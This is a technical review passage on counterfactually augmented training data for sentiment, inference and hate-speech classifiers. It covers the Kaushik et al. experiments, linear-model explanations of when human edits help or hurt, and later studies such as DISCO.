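Two workers revising the same review seldom changed the same words. Kaushik and colleagues divided the number of positions that both workers changed by the number that either changed, and got an average of 25.5%. The overlap was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens and 16.2% for the longest. In a long review, the reviewer expresses a verdict in many places, and a worker can reverse it in many ways. One worker's revision may therefore leave unchanged a phrase that another worker thought essential.

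For the second dataset, Kaushik and colleagues used sentence pairs from SNLI, a standard collection for natural language inference. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and the label describes how the hypothesis relates to the premise. Workers wrote four revisions per pair, changing only the hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels, then only the premise. For example, the hypothesis "Students are indoors" follows from a premise about students in a lecture hall. One worker changed it to "Students are on the soccer field", which contradicts the premise. Three other workers checked each revision. The researchers dropped the roughly 9% of the data that lacked a full set of valid revisions, and had 6,664 revised pairs for training.

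Workers took about five minutes to revise a review and four to revise a sentence. They earned $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per check. The whole study cost $10,778.14, or about 94 cents for each of the 11,504 revisions in the final datasets.

### How pairing cancels a spurious word

In the made-up example from the first section, reversing the verdict of every horror review balanced "horror" across the two labels. This works for any starting counts. Suppose a word occurs in *a* negative reviews and *b* positive ones, and no editor touches it. Adding a reversed copy of each review creates *a* more positive reviews and *b* more negative ones that contain the word. The word now occurs in *a* + *b* reviews of each kind, so it does not predict the label by itself.

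The counts move the other way for a word that editors do change. In this invented example, "terrible" starts out in 45 negative reviews and 5 positive ones. The editors remove it from all 45 negative reviews, leave it in the 5 positive ones, which now get a negative verdict, and add it to 35 other positive reviews to make them negative.

| | "horror", negative | "horror", positive | "terrible", negative | "terrible", positive |
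|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 80 | 20 | 45 | 5 |
| Revised copies | 20 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Both together | 100 | 100 | 85 | 5 |

The negative share for "horror" falls from 80% to 50%, while the share for "terrible" rises from 90% to 94%. For a classifier trained on both sets of reviews, "horror" is therefore less useful for predicting the label, and "terrible" is slightly more useful.

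Whether the second change is welcome depends on what counts as spurious. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that no single word should predict the label in a language-understanding task, because a competent reader knows that even "amazing" can occur in a sarcastic or negated sentence. They test a word with the statistic

z = (p̂ − ½) / √(1/(4n)),

where n is the number of reviews containing the word and p̂ is the share of them with the label in question. For "horror", z falls from 6 to 0. For "terrible", it rises from about 5.7 to 8.4. By this standard, the editors removed one artifact and strengthened another. Kaushik and colleagues have a different aim. They want a classifier to drop words unrelated to the verdict, and they are content for it to rely on "excellent" and "awful", which mean much the same in a review of a kettle.

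In the revised copies alone (the middle row of the table), "horror" predicts a *positive* label. A classifier trained only on originals should therefore do badly on revisions, and vice versa. This happened with a support vector machine (SVM), here a linear classifier that gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. After training on 1,707 originals, it scored 51.0% on revised reviews. After training on the revisions instead, it scored 91.2% on revised reviews and 58.3% on originals.

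The weights changed as the counting argument predicts. Linear classifiers trained on either half alone relied on words such as "script", "minutes", "my" and "will", as well as the genre words. Editors had no reason to change these words, and after training on both halves, the words no longer ranked among the strongest predictors.

### Accuracy against a control of the same size

Kaushik and colleagues compared training on 1,707 original reviews plus their revisions with training on about 3,400 unedited reviews, using five kinds of classifier. The SVM and naive Bayes classifiers use word frequencies. The Bi-LSTM is a neural network without pretraining that reads text in both directions. The ELMo classifier builds on pretrained word representations, and BERT is a pretrained language model that they finetuned. In each cell, the first number is for the model trained only on unedited reviews and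 the second is for the model trained with edits.

| Classifier | Original reviews (%) | Revised reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 85.1 → 83.7 | 54.3 → 87.3 |
| Naive Bayes | 82.4 → 86.1 | 48.2 → 91.2 |
| ELMo | 82.4 → 85.0 | 61.1 → 92.0 |
| Bi-LSTM | 80.4 → 81.5 | 59.6 → 92.0 |
| BERT | 90.2 → 88.5 | 86.1 → 95.1 |

Every classifier became more accurate on revised reviews, four of the five by more than 30 points. BERT gained 9 points, mainly because it had less room to improve. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT's pretraining exposed it to much more text, in which the spurious patterns may not have held.

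Any loss of accuracy on original reviews was small. Kaushik and colleagues write that the controls did slightly better on these reviews, but that is true only of the SVM and BERT. The other three classifiers did better with edits. BERT's loss of 1.7 points is about 8 of the 488 test reviews, which could easily be chance. Its gain on revised reviews is about 44 reviews.

BERT classified revised reviews more accurately when finetuned on pairs of original and revised reviews than on a larger set of originals alone. It reached 95.1% on revised reviews with 1,707 pairs and 88.3% with 19,000 originals, although the larger set gave better accuracy on original reviews, at 93.2%. Adding the revisions to the 19,000 reviews raised accuracy on revised reviews to 93.9% and left accuracy on originals unchanged.

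The SVM's result with the same mixture is harder to explain by cancellation. Its score on revised reviews rose from 60.9% to 76.2%, although only about one review in eleven had a revised partner. If "horror" occurred in 800 negative and 200 positive reviews, and editors revised 9% of them, the share of reviews containing the word that were negative would fall only from 80% to 75%. Part of the SVM's gain probably came from learning the words that editors often insert.

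### Can the classifiers tell which reviews are edited?

A classifier that recognises edited text could do well on both tests while still relying on spurious features. For example, it could treat "horror" as a negative sign in reviews that look original and as a positive sign in reviews that look edited. Recognising an edit would not be enough to predict the label, since half of the edited reviews are positive.

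Kaushik and colleagues tested this by training models to tell original reviews from revised ones. BERT was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the revisions leave traces that it could have used. The sentence pairs showed few such traces. BERT scored 64.8% on revised premises and 69.7% on revised hypotheses, while always answering "revised" would score 66.7%.

The SVM's results count against this explanation. The SVM gives each word a single weight, so it cannot weight "horror" differently in original and edited reviews, yet its score on revised reviews rose by 33 points. Reviews from other websites, which nobody edited, provide a second check. A classifier that had only learned to switch rules should treat them like originals and score no higher than the control.

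The revised test may still overstate the benefit, because its reviews came from the same pool of workers as the revised training reviews. The words these workers inserted most often included "bad" for negative verdicts and "great", "good" and "best" for positive ones. A classifier trained on the edits learns these habits, which raises its score on the revised test. Consistent with this, *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) found that training on the crowdsourced edits gave the best scores on human-edited tests, but looser, machine-written edits did better on most reviews from other sources. The gains of 30 points or more are therefore a poor guide to how much the edits help elsewhere.

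### Reviews from other sources

Kaushik and colleagues tested the same classifiers on Amazon reviews of products such as appliances and software, on Twitter posts, and on Yelp reviews of businesses.

| Classifier | Amazon (%) | Twitter (%) | Yelp (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 74.7 → 77.1 | 61.2 → 66.5 | 81.8 → 87.6 |
| Naive Bayes | 66.9 → 82.6 | 64.6 → 73.9 | 77.5 → 89.6 |
| ELMo | 79.1 → 78.4 | 69.5 → 70.0 | 82.0 → 87.2 |
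| Bi-LSTM | 65.9 → 82.7 | 55.3 → 68.7 | 78.0 → 86.2 |
| BERT | 80.0 → 85.1 | 79.3 → 82.9 | 85.3 → 89.4 |

Edits helped in 14 of the 15 comparisons; the exception was ELMo on Amazon reviews, which lost 0.7 points. This is the best evidence in the paper that label-changing edits help classifiers generalize, because the control training sets were as large as the augmented ones and none of the test texts came from the editors.

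These test sets had unequal numbers of positive and negative texts, so a classifier that predicted one label too often could gain or lose points for that reason alone. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, repeated the comparison on balanced sets, without ELMo and with a different Bi-LSTM. The edits helped in all 12 comparisons, but some of the largest gains shrank. On Amazon reviews, the gain fell from 15.7 points to 4.3 for naive Bayes and from 16.8 to 2.5 for the Bi-LSTM. BERT's gain fell to 3.3 points on Amazon and 2.3 on Yelp, but rose to 10.2 on Twitter. For most of these models, a fair estimate of the gain on new sources is a few points.

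### Sentence pairs

In natural language inference, the edits had a clearer cost. These are BERT's scores:

| Training data | Original pairs (%) | Revised premises (%) | Revised hypotheses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 originals | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 8,300, originals and revisions | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

Compared with the control of the same size, training with edits lowered accuracy on original pairs by 4.3 points and raised it on revised premises by 20 points. BERT trained on 500,000 ordinary pairs, sixty times as many, still scored 10 points lower on revised premises than BERT trained with edits. On revised hypotheses, however, training on the 500,000 ordinary pairs gave higher accuracy than training with edits.

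Revised premises are hard because of a shortcut in SNLI. The people who wrote its hypotheses had habits that often let a classifier guess the label without the premise. A Bi-LSTM given only the hypotheses, and trained on all 500,000 pairs, scored 69.0% on original pairs. It scored only 15.4% on revised premises, far below the one-third or so expected from guessing, because those pairs keep the hypothesis but change the label.

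The revisions cancel this shortcut just as they cancel "horror". Each original hypothesis appears in the training data with three premises, once under each label, so the hypothesis alone does not predict the label. With the revisions in its training data, the hypothesis-only Bi-LSTM scored 44.0% on original pairs, against 60.2% for a control of the same size. BERT may have done worse on original pairs partly because it lost this shortcut, which still works on the ordinary test. But Huang and colleagues found that the revisions gave no advantage over ordinary data on pairs from other sources, which suggests that the edits did not also teach BERT to reason better about sentences in general.

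### A causal account

The counting argument shows how a spurious word loses its association with the label. It does not explain why a classifier relies on that word in the first place, when better evidence is in the same review. In their follow-up, Kaushik and colleagues offer an answer based on a small linear model. Let x₁ be a feature that determines the label y, such as the reviewer's judgement of the film, and let x₂ be a feature that does not, such as its genre. A hidden common cause z links the two:

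x₁ = bz + u₁

x₂ = cz + u₂

y = ax₁ + u₃

Each u is independent random noise. With perfect measurement, ordinary least-squares regression of y on both features gives x₁ the weight *a* and the spurious feature, x₂, the weight zero.

Suppose the classifier receives x₁ with extra noise added. If a, b and c are 1, and z and every noise term, including the new one, have a variance of 1, the weight on x₁ falls from 1 to 0.6 and the weight on x₂ rises from 0 to 0.2. Because x₂ shares a cause with x₁, it provides some of the information that the noise obscures. As the noise on x₁ grows without limit, the weights approach 0 and 0.5. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a neural network trained on limited data is in a similar position because it represents the content of a review imperfectly.

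Editing removes the correlation between x₁ and x₂. If every film appears once with a good verdict and once with a bad one, genre provides no information about the verdict. The weight on x₂ is then zero, however noisy the measurement of x₁.

One can also treat the reviewer's opinion as the cause of the words. In that version, a classifier gives the spurious feature some weight even without measurement noise. The editor tries to write the review that would have existed if the opinion had been different and everything else the same. Pairing the original and edited reviews removes the spurious link here too. Kaushik and colleagues call their analysis speculative and acknowledge the gap between a two-feature model and real text.

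### Testing the account with noise

Under this account, if the words that editors change play the role of x₁, scrambling them in the training data should push a classifier towards spurious features and damage it most on new sources. Scrambling the other words should do relatively little harm there, and might even help.

To test this, Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers on the 1,707 original reviews after replacing some words with random ones. This table shows the classifiers' average accuracy over five runs when they replaced no words, all the words that editors had changed, or all the words that editors had left unchanged.

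| Classifier and test | No noise (%) | Noise in edited words (%) | Noise in unedited words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, original reviews | 87.8 | 76.7 | 78.0 |
| SVM, revised reviews | 51.8 | 17.1 | 74.3 |
| SVM, Amazon | 73.2 | 46.5 | 76.9 |
| SVM, Yelp | 79.9 | 51.5 | 81.4 |
| BERT, original reviews | 87.4 | 69.0 | 71.3 |
| BERT, revised reviews | 82.2 | 31.8 | 81.0 |
| BERT, Amazon | 76.2 | 56.1 | 61.8 |
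| BERT, Yelp | 83.7 | 52.3 | 70.1 |

The SVM results matched the prediction. Both kinds of noise lowered its score by about 10 points on original reviews. On Yelp, noise in the edited words lowered its score by 28 points, to near chance, while noise in the unedited words raised it slightly.

The SVM trained only on the words that editors leave alone scored 17.1% on revised reviews, giving the other 83% their old label. The unedited part of a review therefore carries a good deal of information about the original label, even though it is compatible with either label. That information helps on ordinary test reviews, where the SVM scored 76.7%.

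BERT's results support the prediction only in relative terms. Replacing all the unedited words lowered its accuracy on Yelp by 13.6 points, while replacing the edited words lowered it by 31.4. Editors leave most of a review unchanged, so replacing the unedited words removes much more text. This loss may lower accuracy more for a model that reads words in context than for one that adds up weights.

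BERT's scores without noise may also be too low. Replacing 10% of the unedited words raised its accuracy on revised reviews from 82.2% to 92.8%, and replacing 10% of the words that another network's attention had picked out raised it to 91.2%. Because two such different changes raised accuracy by nearly the same amount, a weak baseline run is the more likely cause. The comparison between edited and unedited words does not depend on that baseline.

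Replacing automatically chosen words did not have the same effect as replacing the words people had edited. When Kaushik and colleagues replaced all the words that attention had marked as important, the SVM's accuracy on Yelp fell only from 79.9% to 75.9%. The human editors had evidently identified something that attention missed. Programs that rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment also produced less useful training data than the human editors did.

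In natural language inference, the prediction again held only partly. BERT had to decide whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it, in pairs where annotators had highlighted at least ten words as relevant to the label. Noise in the highlighted words lowered accuracy by 19.7 points on the ordinary test and by 21 to 32 points on four other test sets. Noise in the remaining words lowered accuracy by 6.2 points on the ordinary test and by 2 to 6 points on the other four, so it did not improve performance on new data.

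### What changed with later models

All these scores come from old models, and the weakness that the edits address was already smaller in BERT than in the others. After training on 1,707 original reviews, the Bi-LSTM scored 24 points lower on revised reviews than on original ones, and BERT only 5 points lower. Later classifiers did not fully close the gap. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) reports 96.3% accuracy on ordinary IMDb reviews and 84.8% on expert-edited versions. The 2026 classifier in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, described earlier, had a gap of 24 points before augmentation.

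The evidence is divided on whether human edits help newer models with new sources. *CREST* (2023) reports that the edits improved a later classifier, SPECTRA, on every outside set of reviews. In *PairCFR*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) finetuned BERT and three other pretrained models on the same edits, with ten runs per model for sentiment and controls of equal size. For one of these models, T5, ordinary finetuning on the edits always did worse on outside reviews than a method that used no edits. By 2024, then, a developer could make T5 more robust on new sources without paying anyone to rewrite reviews. The method without edits also used a different training loss, so the result does not show that the edits themselves did harm.

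## Why do edited examples sometimes fail to help, or make a classifier worse?

Human edits have helped least in natural language inference, where Huang and colleagues found them no more useful than the same number of ordinary sentence pairs. One reason is that an edited example mostly repeats the original. Edits can also make a classifier worse. Editors change only some of the evidence for a label, and the classifier learns to ignore the rest. They also tend to use the same few words, which can become new spurious features.

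### Edited copies repeat most of the seed

In that comparison, Huang and colleagues finetuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT pretrained on more text, and tested it on MNLI, a dataset for the same task with premises from ten sources. They drew five samples of ordinary pairs as controls and ran each round of training 20 times with varying settings.

They also counted the different words and phrases in each training set:

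| Training set | Words | Two-word phrases | Four-word phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 seeds | 3,500 | 13,000 | 21,500 |
| 8,300 seeds and edited copies | 4,800 | 21,600 | 42,500 |
| 8,300 ordinary pairs | 6,200 | 30,400 | 60,200 |

The augmented set has only about 70% as many different phrases as the ordinary set of the same size. The 6,600 edited copies added 21,000 four-word phrases to the seeds, or about three each, while the same number of new ordinary pairs would have added nearly six each. The edited copies added fewer because editors were asked to change as little as possible. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on the seeds and edits together worked better than training on the seeds alone because the edits added vocabulary, which any new examples would have done.

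Even if an edited example adds less than a new one, this would not matter if edits were cheap enough. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, studied this trade-off with BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Workers changed up to four words in each question, usually so that the answer changed, and turned about 4,000 seed questions into 17,000. Let r be the cost of an edited question divided by the cost of a new one. A group of one seed question and c − 1 edits then costs as much as 1 + (c − 1)r new questions, so the money for b new questions buys b/(1 + (c − 1)r) groups.

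With a budget of 1,500 and groups of four, the number of questions depends heavily on r, the cost of an edit relative to a new question. If r is 1, the budget covers 375 groups, or 1,500 questions. If r is 1/3, it covers 750 groups, or 3,000 questions.

Khashabi and colleagues found that edited questions were a better use of a fixed budget than new ones when an edit cost at most 60% as much as a new question. They summarise the gain at 60% as 9% on questions edited by experts and 4.5% on questions from another collection, although the caption to their plot gives 3% to 5%. When edited and new questions cost the same, they were about equally useful on two of the three tests.

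So the case for edits depends on their price, which is uncertain. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question, but they assumed a price of $0.60 for each original BoolQ question because they did not know the actual figure. Joshi and He cite a later finding by Bowman and colleagues that editing an example costs about as much as writing one, in which case edits save no money.

### Evidence that editors leave unchanged

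Repetition and price can explain why edits bring no advantage, but not why they sometimes do harm. Joshi and He offer an explanation based on a small linear model. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, a set of robust features x_r and a set of spurious features x_s. Given the label, the features are normally distributed with variance 1 and means yμ_r and yμ_s. The longer the vector μ_r or μ_s, the better those features predict the label. In the calculations below, both vectors have length 1, so the spurious features are as informative as the robust ones in the training data.

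The classifier is a least-squares regression with unlimited data. Its weights are

w = Cov(x, x)⁻¹ Cov(x, y),

which comes to ⅓[μ_r, μ_s]. It relies equally on both sets of features. The ideal classifier, which ignores the spurious features, has the weights ½[μ_r, 0].

A complete edit shifts the robust features by −2yμ_r, to where examples with the other label lie, and leaves the spurious features unchanged. The spurious features are then uncorrelated with both the label and the robust features, so they get zero weight, and the result is exactly the ideal classifier.

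Editors rarely make complete edits, because they can often change a label by changing one detail. In an example from Joshi and He, the premise describes a woman standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis that the two children are eating something follows from it. Changing "eating" to "drinking" makes the hypothesis false, but so would changing "two" to "three". If the editor changes only the verb, "two" appears in both versions, under opposite labels. The same happens to "horror" in an edited film review, so the classifier cannot distinguish "two", which was good evidence, from "horror", which was not.

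The model can express this by splitting the robust features into x_r1, which editors change, and x_r2, which they leave alone. The edited share of the robust signal is a = ‖μ_r1‖². Training on the seeds and the incomplete edits gives the weights [μ_r1/(1 + a), 0, 0]. The classifier doesn't use the spurious features, but it doesn't use the unedited robust ones either.

### How much must the edits cover?

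Incomplete edits therefore replace one fault with another. Joshi and He compare the two faults on test data in which the spurious features no longer help predict the label. They define error as the mean squared difference between a classifier's output and the ideal classifier's.

Without edits, the difference is

(1/6) μ_r·x_r − (1/3) μ_s·x_s.

The mean square of μ_r·x_r is 2 and that of μ_s·x_s is 1. The two are unrelated in the test data, so the error is 2/36 + 1/9 = 1/6.

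With incomplete edits, the difference is

½ μ_r2·x_r2 − [(1 − a)/(2(1 + a))] μ_r1·x_r1.

Squaring this and taking the average gives an error of (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)). The error is zero when the edits cover all of the robust signal and ½ when they cover none of it. At a = 0.5 it is 1/6, the same as without edits, so in this model edits do harm if they cover less than half of the robust signal.

Joshi and He give a higher threshold, (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767, because their proof mistakenly sets the covariance between the edited and unedited robust features to zero. These features are independent given the label, but they are correlated over the whole dataset because both depend on the label. Omitting the covariance gives an error of ½ + a/(1 + a) − a, which leads to the 0.767 threshold. Their conclusion that incomplete edits can do harm still holds, but edits need to cover less than they state.

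*Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls a classifier's neglect of unedited evidence "myopia" and measures it by the angle between the classifier's weights and the ideal weights. With the signal strengths used above, the cosine of this angle is √0.5 without edits and √a with them. The two are equal when a is 0.5, the same threshold as before.

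The linear model can also give accuracies, which are easier to interpret than squared differences. This table shows the accuracies it implies on test data where the spurious features still predict the label as they did in training, no longer predict it, or predict the opposite label.

| Training data | Spurious link holds | Spurious link gone | Spurious link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 92% | 76% | 50% |
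| Edits covering all robust features | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Edits covering three quarters | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Edits covering half | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Edits covering a quarter | 69% | 69% | 69% |

Even perfect edits lower the score by 8 points when the spurious link still holds in the test data, so a lower score on ordinary test data doesn't by itself mean the edits are bad. When the link is reversed in the test data, edits that cover only a quarter of the signal work much better than no edits. The same edited dataset can therefore appear to help in one study and hurt in another because the test data differ.

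The threshold also depends on how strong the spurious features are. If their squared strength is s and that of the robust features is 1, edits must cover more than 1/(1 + s) of the robust signal to raise accuracy on data where the spurious correlation no longer holds. This threshold is 80% when s is 1/4 and 20% when s is 4. Edits are therefore most useful when a dataset contains strong spurious features.

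This helps to explain why edits have worked better for film reviews than for sentence pairs. Fan and colleagues argue that sentiment depends on relatively few features, most of which an editor will change, while inference depends on many. The amount of editing also matters, because an editor usually has to change several remarks to make a negative review positive, but can often reverse the relation between two sentences by changing a single word.

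Editors tend to change a review's sentiment by replacing words and keeping the sentence structure, so the training pairs do little to teach the role of a word like "but". Fan and colleagues found that many of the mistakes made by a RoBERTa model trained on edited reviews involved complicated sentences. One was a favourable comment that began "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style". A model trained on ordinary reviews gave the correct label a probability of 0.99, while the model trained with edits gave "negative" a slightly higher probability than "positive". Fan and colleagues picked this example and four others to illustrate the point, so it does not show how common such errors are.

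### Training on one kind of edit

The linear model represents language crudely, as a sum of separate features. Joshi and He tested its main prediction on real edits by sorting the human revisions of SNLI pairs into types. A word swap replaces a few words with others of the same part of speech, such as "swimming" with "running". An insertion only adds words, as when "the man" becomes "the tall man". Both types of edit change the correct label, so the test compares token substitution with token addition among label-changing edits.

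For each type, they finetuned RoBERTa on 700 seeds and 700 edited copies, and compared the result with a control model trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. They first trained each model five times on the same data, varying only the random starting point. They then repeated the experiment with five different samples of training data. The table gives mean accuracy in both experiments.

| Training data | Word swaps, one sample (%) | Word swaps, five samples (%) | Insertions, one sample (%) | Insertions, five samples (%) |
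|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 75.1 | 74.9 | 71.4 |
| Word swaps | 79.7 | 81.8 | 68.6 | 74.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 71.1 | 79.3 | 79.0 |

Training on insertions or word swaps improved accuracy on the same type of edit. In the first experiment, it also lowered accuracy on the other type by 6 to 7 points, as the theory predicts. With different samples, training on insertions still lowered accuracy on word swaps, by 4 points, but training on word swaps raised accuracy on insertions by 2.6 points.

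Insertions may do more harm because an inserted word often adds a detail that the premise doesn't mention. A classifier can then learn the easier rule of looking for extra details, without comparing the other words in the two sentences. Consistent with this, when the edit added or removed a negation, the model trained on insertions scored 57.8% with five samples, against 66.8% for the control, though this test had only 80 examples. Training on replacements of whole phrases, a broader type of edit, led to better results than the control on both word swaps and insertions.

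The harm also depends on the proportion of edited examples. When Joshi and He used 7,000 pairs, of which 700 were edited, training on insertions no longer lowered accuracy on word swaps (80.4%, against 79.9% for the control), and training on word swaps lowered accuracy on insertions by less than a point. The ordinary pairs apparently gave the model enough evidence about the features that the edits did not change. The ordinary pairs also made the edits less useful, as training on word swaps raised accuracy on word swaps by only 3.6 points.

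The BoolQ results fit this pattern, since only 683 of the 9,427 training questions were edited. Training on word swaps improved accuracy on every other type of edit that Joshi and He tested. On insertions, for example, it rose from 57.1% to 66.8%. Training on negations lowered accuracy on word swaps, but by less than 3 points. Including a small share of narrow edits in a large ordinary dataset seems fairly safe.

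### More data and better pretraining

The advantage of edits shrinks as training sets grow. In Joshi and He's tests on MNLI, edited data gave better results than ordinary data when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples, and worse results when it had more. On BoolQ, training on more edited questions lowered the score on questions from another collection. Joshi and He attribute this to editors repeatedly making the same kinds of change, while each batch of ordinary examples brings new kinds of evidence.

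Edits also helped less when the pretrained model was better. With equal amounts of training data, they changed BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 59.7% to 60.2%, which is within the variation between runs, while RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.0%. Joshi and He suggest that a stronger model can already learn from the few examples in ordinary data that contradict a shortcut. In terms of the linear model, such a model already relies less on the spurious features, so edits have to cover more of the robust features to be useful.

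Fan and colleagues got a different result from the same human edits. When they compared training sets of the same size, both BERT and RoBERTa generally did better on new sources if trained with edits, for sentence pairs as well as reviews. Three research groups have now tested RoBERTa on MNLI, and one found that edits made no difference, one that they hurt and one that they helped. Differences in samples, training settings and model versions may matter as much as the edits, and no single result settles whether edits help RoBERTa with sentence pairs.

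### New shortcuts from old habits

The clearest harm Huang and colleagues found involves negation. People often write a false hypothesis by adding "not" or "no", so these words already predict the label "contradiction" in ordinary SNLI data. Editors who have to turn a true hypothesis into a false one do the same. Joshi and He found that, among pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis, the edits had made contradictions an even larger majority.

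One test of this shortcut adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces "not" without changing the correct label. Huang and colleagues found that RoBERTa did worse on this test after training on seeds and edits than after training on ordinary pairs. It also did worse than after training on the 1,700 seeds alone, so the harm came from adding the edits and not from a shortage of data.

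Joshi and He measured a similar loss. Accuracy on the same test was 57.5% after training on ordinary pairs and 49.6% after training on an equal number of pairs with edits. Because the added phrase is unnatural, they also tested on MNLI pairs whose hypothesis contains a negation word but whose label is not "contradiction". On those pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

The problem with negation is that editors added a word too consistently, which linked it to one label. Variety in the rest of the dataset would not remove that link, so incomplete coverage does not explain the problem.

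Edited examples can also teach a classifier to rely too heavily on words that are relevant to the label but do not decide it. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, studied classifiers that detect sexism and hate speech. In their data, 79% of the edits that made a sexist post harmless changed a gendered word. One editor replaced "Females" with "AI" in "Females should not commentate on sport". Only that word differs between the two versions, so the pair teaches a classifier that "females" makes the post sexist.

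Such edits still helped on data from new sources. BERT's F1 score for sexism rose from 0.56 to 0.66 against a control with the same number of training examples. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. But an average over all posts can hide mistakes on harmless posts that mention women or minorities.

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, therefore tested BERT on posts that came from new sources and all contained gendered or identity words. In each cell, the first number is for BERT trained without edited examples and the second is for BERT trained with them.

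| Task | Harmless posts flagged | Harmful posts missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% | 0.57 → 0.65 |
| Hate speech | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% | 0.60 → 0.65 |

The test set for sexism had 1,178 sexist posts and 1,046 harmless ones. The classifier trained with edited examples caught about 365 more sexist posts than the one trained without them, and wrongly flagged about 220 more harmless ones. Its overall score improved, but more of its errors fell on people who may be describing their own lives or reporting abuse. Some of this change could come from the classifier flagging posts of all kinds more often. Comparing the two classifiers at the same rate of missed sexist posts would separate that from an effect specific to identity words.

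A second test, HateCheck, gives better evidence that the choice of edited words matters. It consists of short texts written to probe particular weaknesses, many of which mention identities harmlessly. Models trained only on edits to core words, such as gendered words for sexism, flagged more of the harmless texts than the other models did. Training on a mixture of these edits and more general ones, such as inserted negations, reduced false alarms for hate speech without lowering F1.

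In one exception to the rise in false alarms, training on the full set of hate speech edits cut BERT's false alarm rate on HateCheck from 24% to 8%. Sen and colleagues found that the model now correctly classified texts such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" as harmless. More than half of the edits had changed emotional words, which probably taught the model to use the attitude expressed towards a group as well as the group's name.

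### Edits that change or assume the wrong thing

An edit can also change a spurious feature by mistake, instead of the evidence that bears on the label. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Plyler and Chi, 2025) describes a classifier that should judge only the smell of a beer from reviews such as "This beer smells great. It tastes fantastic." If the editing program picks the wrong sentence, it changes "fantastic" to "terrible" and gives the copy a negative label for smell. Training on the original and the copy then teaches the classifier to judge smell by taste.

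The damage depends on how often the program changes the wrong sentence. Suppose the smell sentence agrees with the label in 95% of the original reviews and the taste sentence in 85%, because good beers tend to be good in both respects. With perfect edits, agreement over the whole augmented set stays at 95% for smell and falls to 50% for taste. If the program changes the wrong sentence in 10% of the copies, the figures are 90.5% and 53.5%, still a large improvement over the original data. If it does so in 60%, they are 68% and 71%, so taste predicts the label better than smell does.

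Harm can begin well before that point. Plyler and Chi call augmentation successful if it widens the gap in mutual information, which measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the label. In this example, the gap narrows once more than about 26% of the edits change the wrong sentence, because those edits weaken the evidence from smell as well. A clumsier mistake, such as replacing the taste sentence with "It smells terrible", does less damage. The resulting review is nonsensical, but it does not teach the classifier that taste decides the label.

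Editing the right feature can also change irrelevant ones. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) warns that this may happen when answers are rewritten to train models that score answers to a user's query. It adds pairs of answers labelled as ties so that the model learns to ignore the irrelevant differences.

Label-preserving edits can also fail because the editor has to guess how a text came about. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, consider a classifier that should judge whether a product review is helpful, regardless of the reviewer's opinion of the product. To teach the classifier to ignore that opinion, an editor writes the review the same person would have written with the opposite opinion, and keeps the helpfulness label.

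In one example, 90% of reviewers are straightforward and 10% are sarcastic. Straightforward reviewers write positively about products they like and negatively about products they dislike. Sarcastic reviewers write positively about products they dislike and neutrally about products they like. Half of all opinions are favourable. A helpful review with a positive tone most likely comes from a straightforward reviewer who likes the product, so the editor writes a negative version.

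This guess is right nine times out of ten. But if the author was sarcastic, the opposite opinion would have produced a neutral review, and an editor who always makes the most likely guess never adds one to the training data. The classifier learns to treat positive and negative reviews alike but learns nothing about neutral ones, so its judgements may still depend on tone when a new source contains many neutral reviews.

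Mouli and colleagues prove that this can happen but do not measure how often it does. They recommend giving editors several plausible contexts to work from, or choosing contexts at random in proportion to their probability. For the positive review, choosing at random would mean writing a neutral version about one time in ten.

### Do more varied edits restore the benefit?

If editors do harm by changing too little or by repeating the same kinds of edit, more varied edits should help. Joshi and He tested this by starting with insertions and adding one type of edit at a time, keeping the training set at 1,400 examples. Accuracy on MNLI rose with the number of edit types, and with all types included it was higher than after training on 1,400 ordinary pairs. Because the size was fixed, the gain must come from what the edits contained.

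In *DISCO*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) sought variety on a much larger scale. They had the language model GPT-3 propose replacements for different parts of a premise, and a second model kept those that made the intended label more likely. To avoid the negation problem, they also filtered out edits that used a negation word as a shortcut. They measured repetition with self-BLEU, which rises as the texts in a set become more alike. The human edits scored 0.79 and the *DISCO* edits 0.23.

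Chen and colleagues found that RoBERTa did better on all ten tests they used when it was trained on 75,000 of these edits than when it was trained on 100,000 ordinary SNLI pairs. The tests covered known shortcuts and data from other sources. Gains ranged from 0.4 points on one part of MNLI to 8.2 points on a test of shortcuts that involve comparing the two sentences. The edited set was smaller, so extra data cannot explain the difference.

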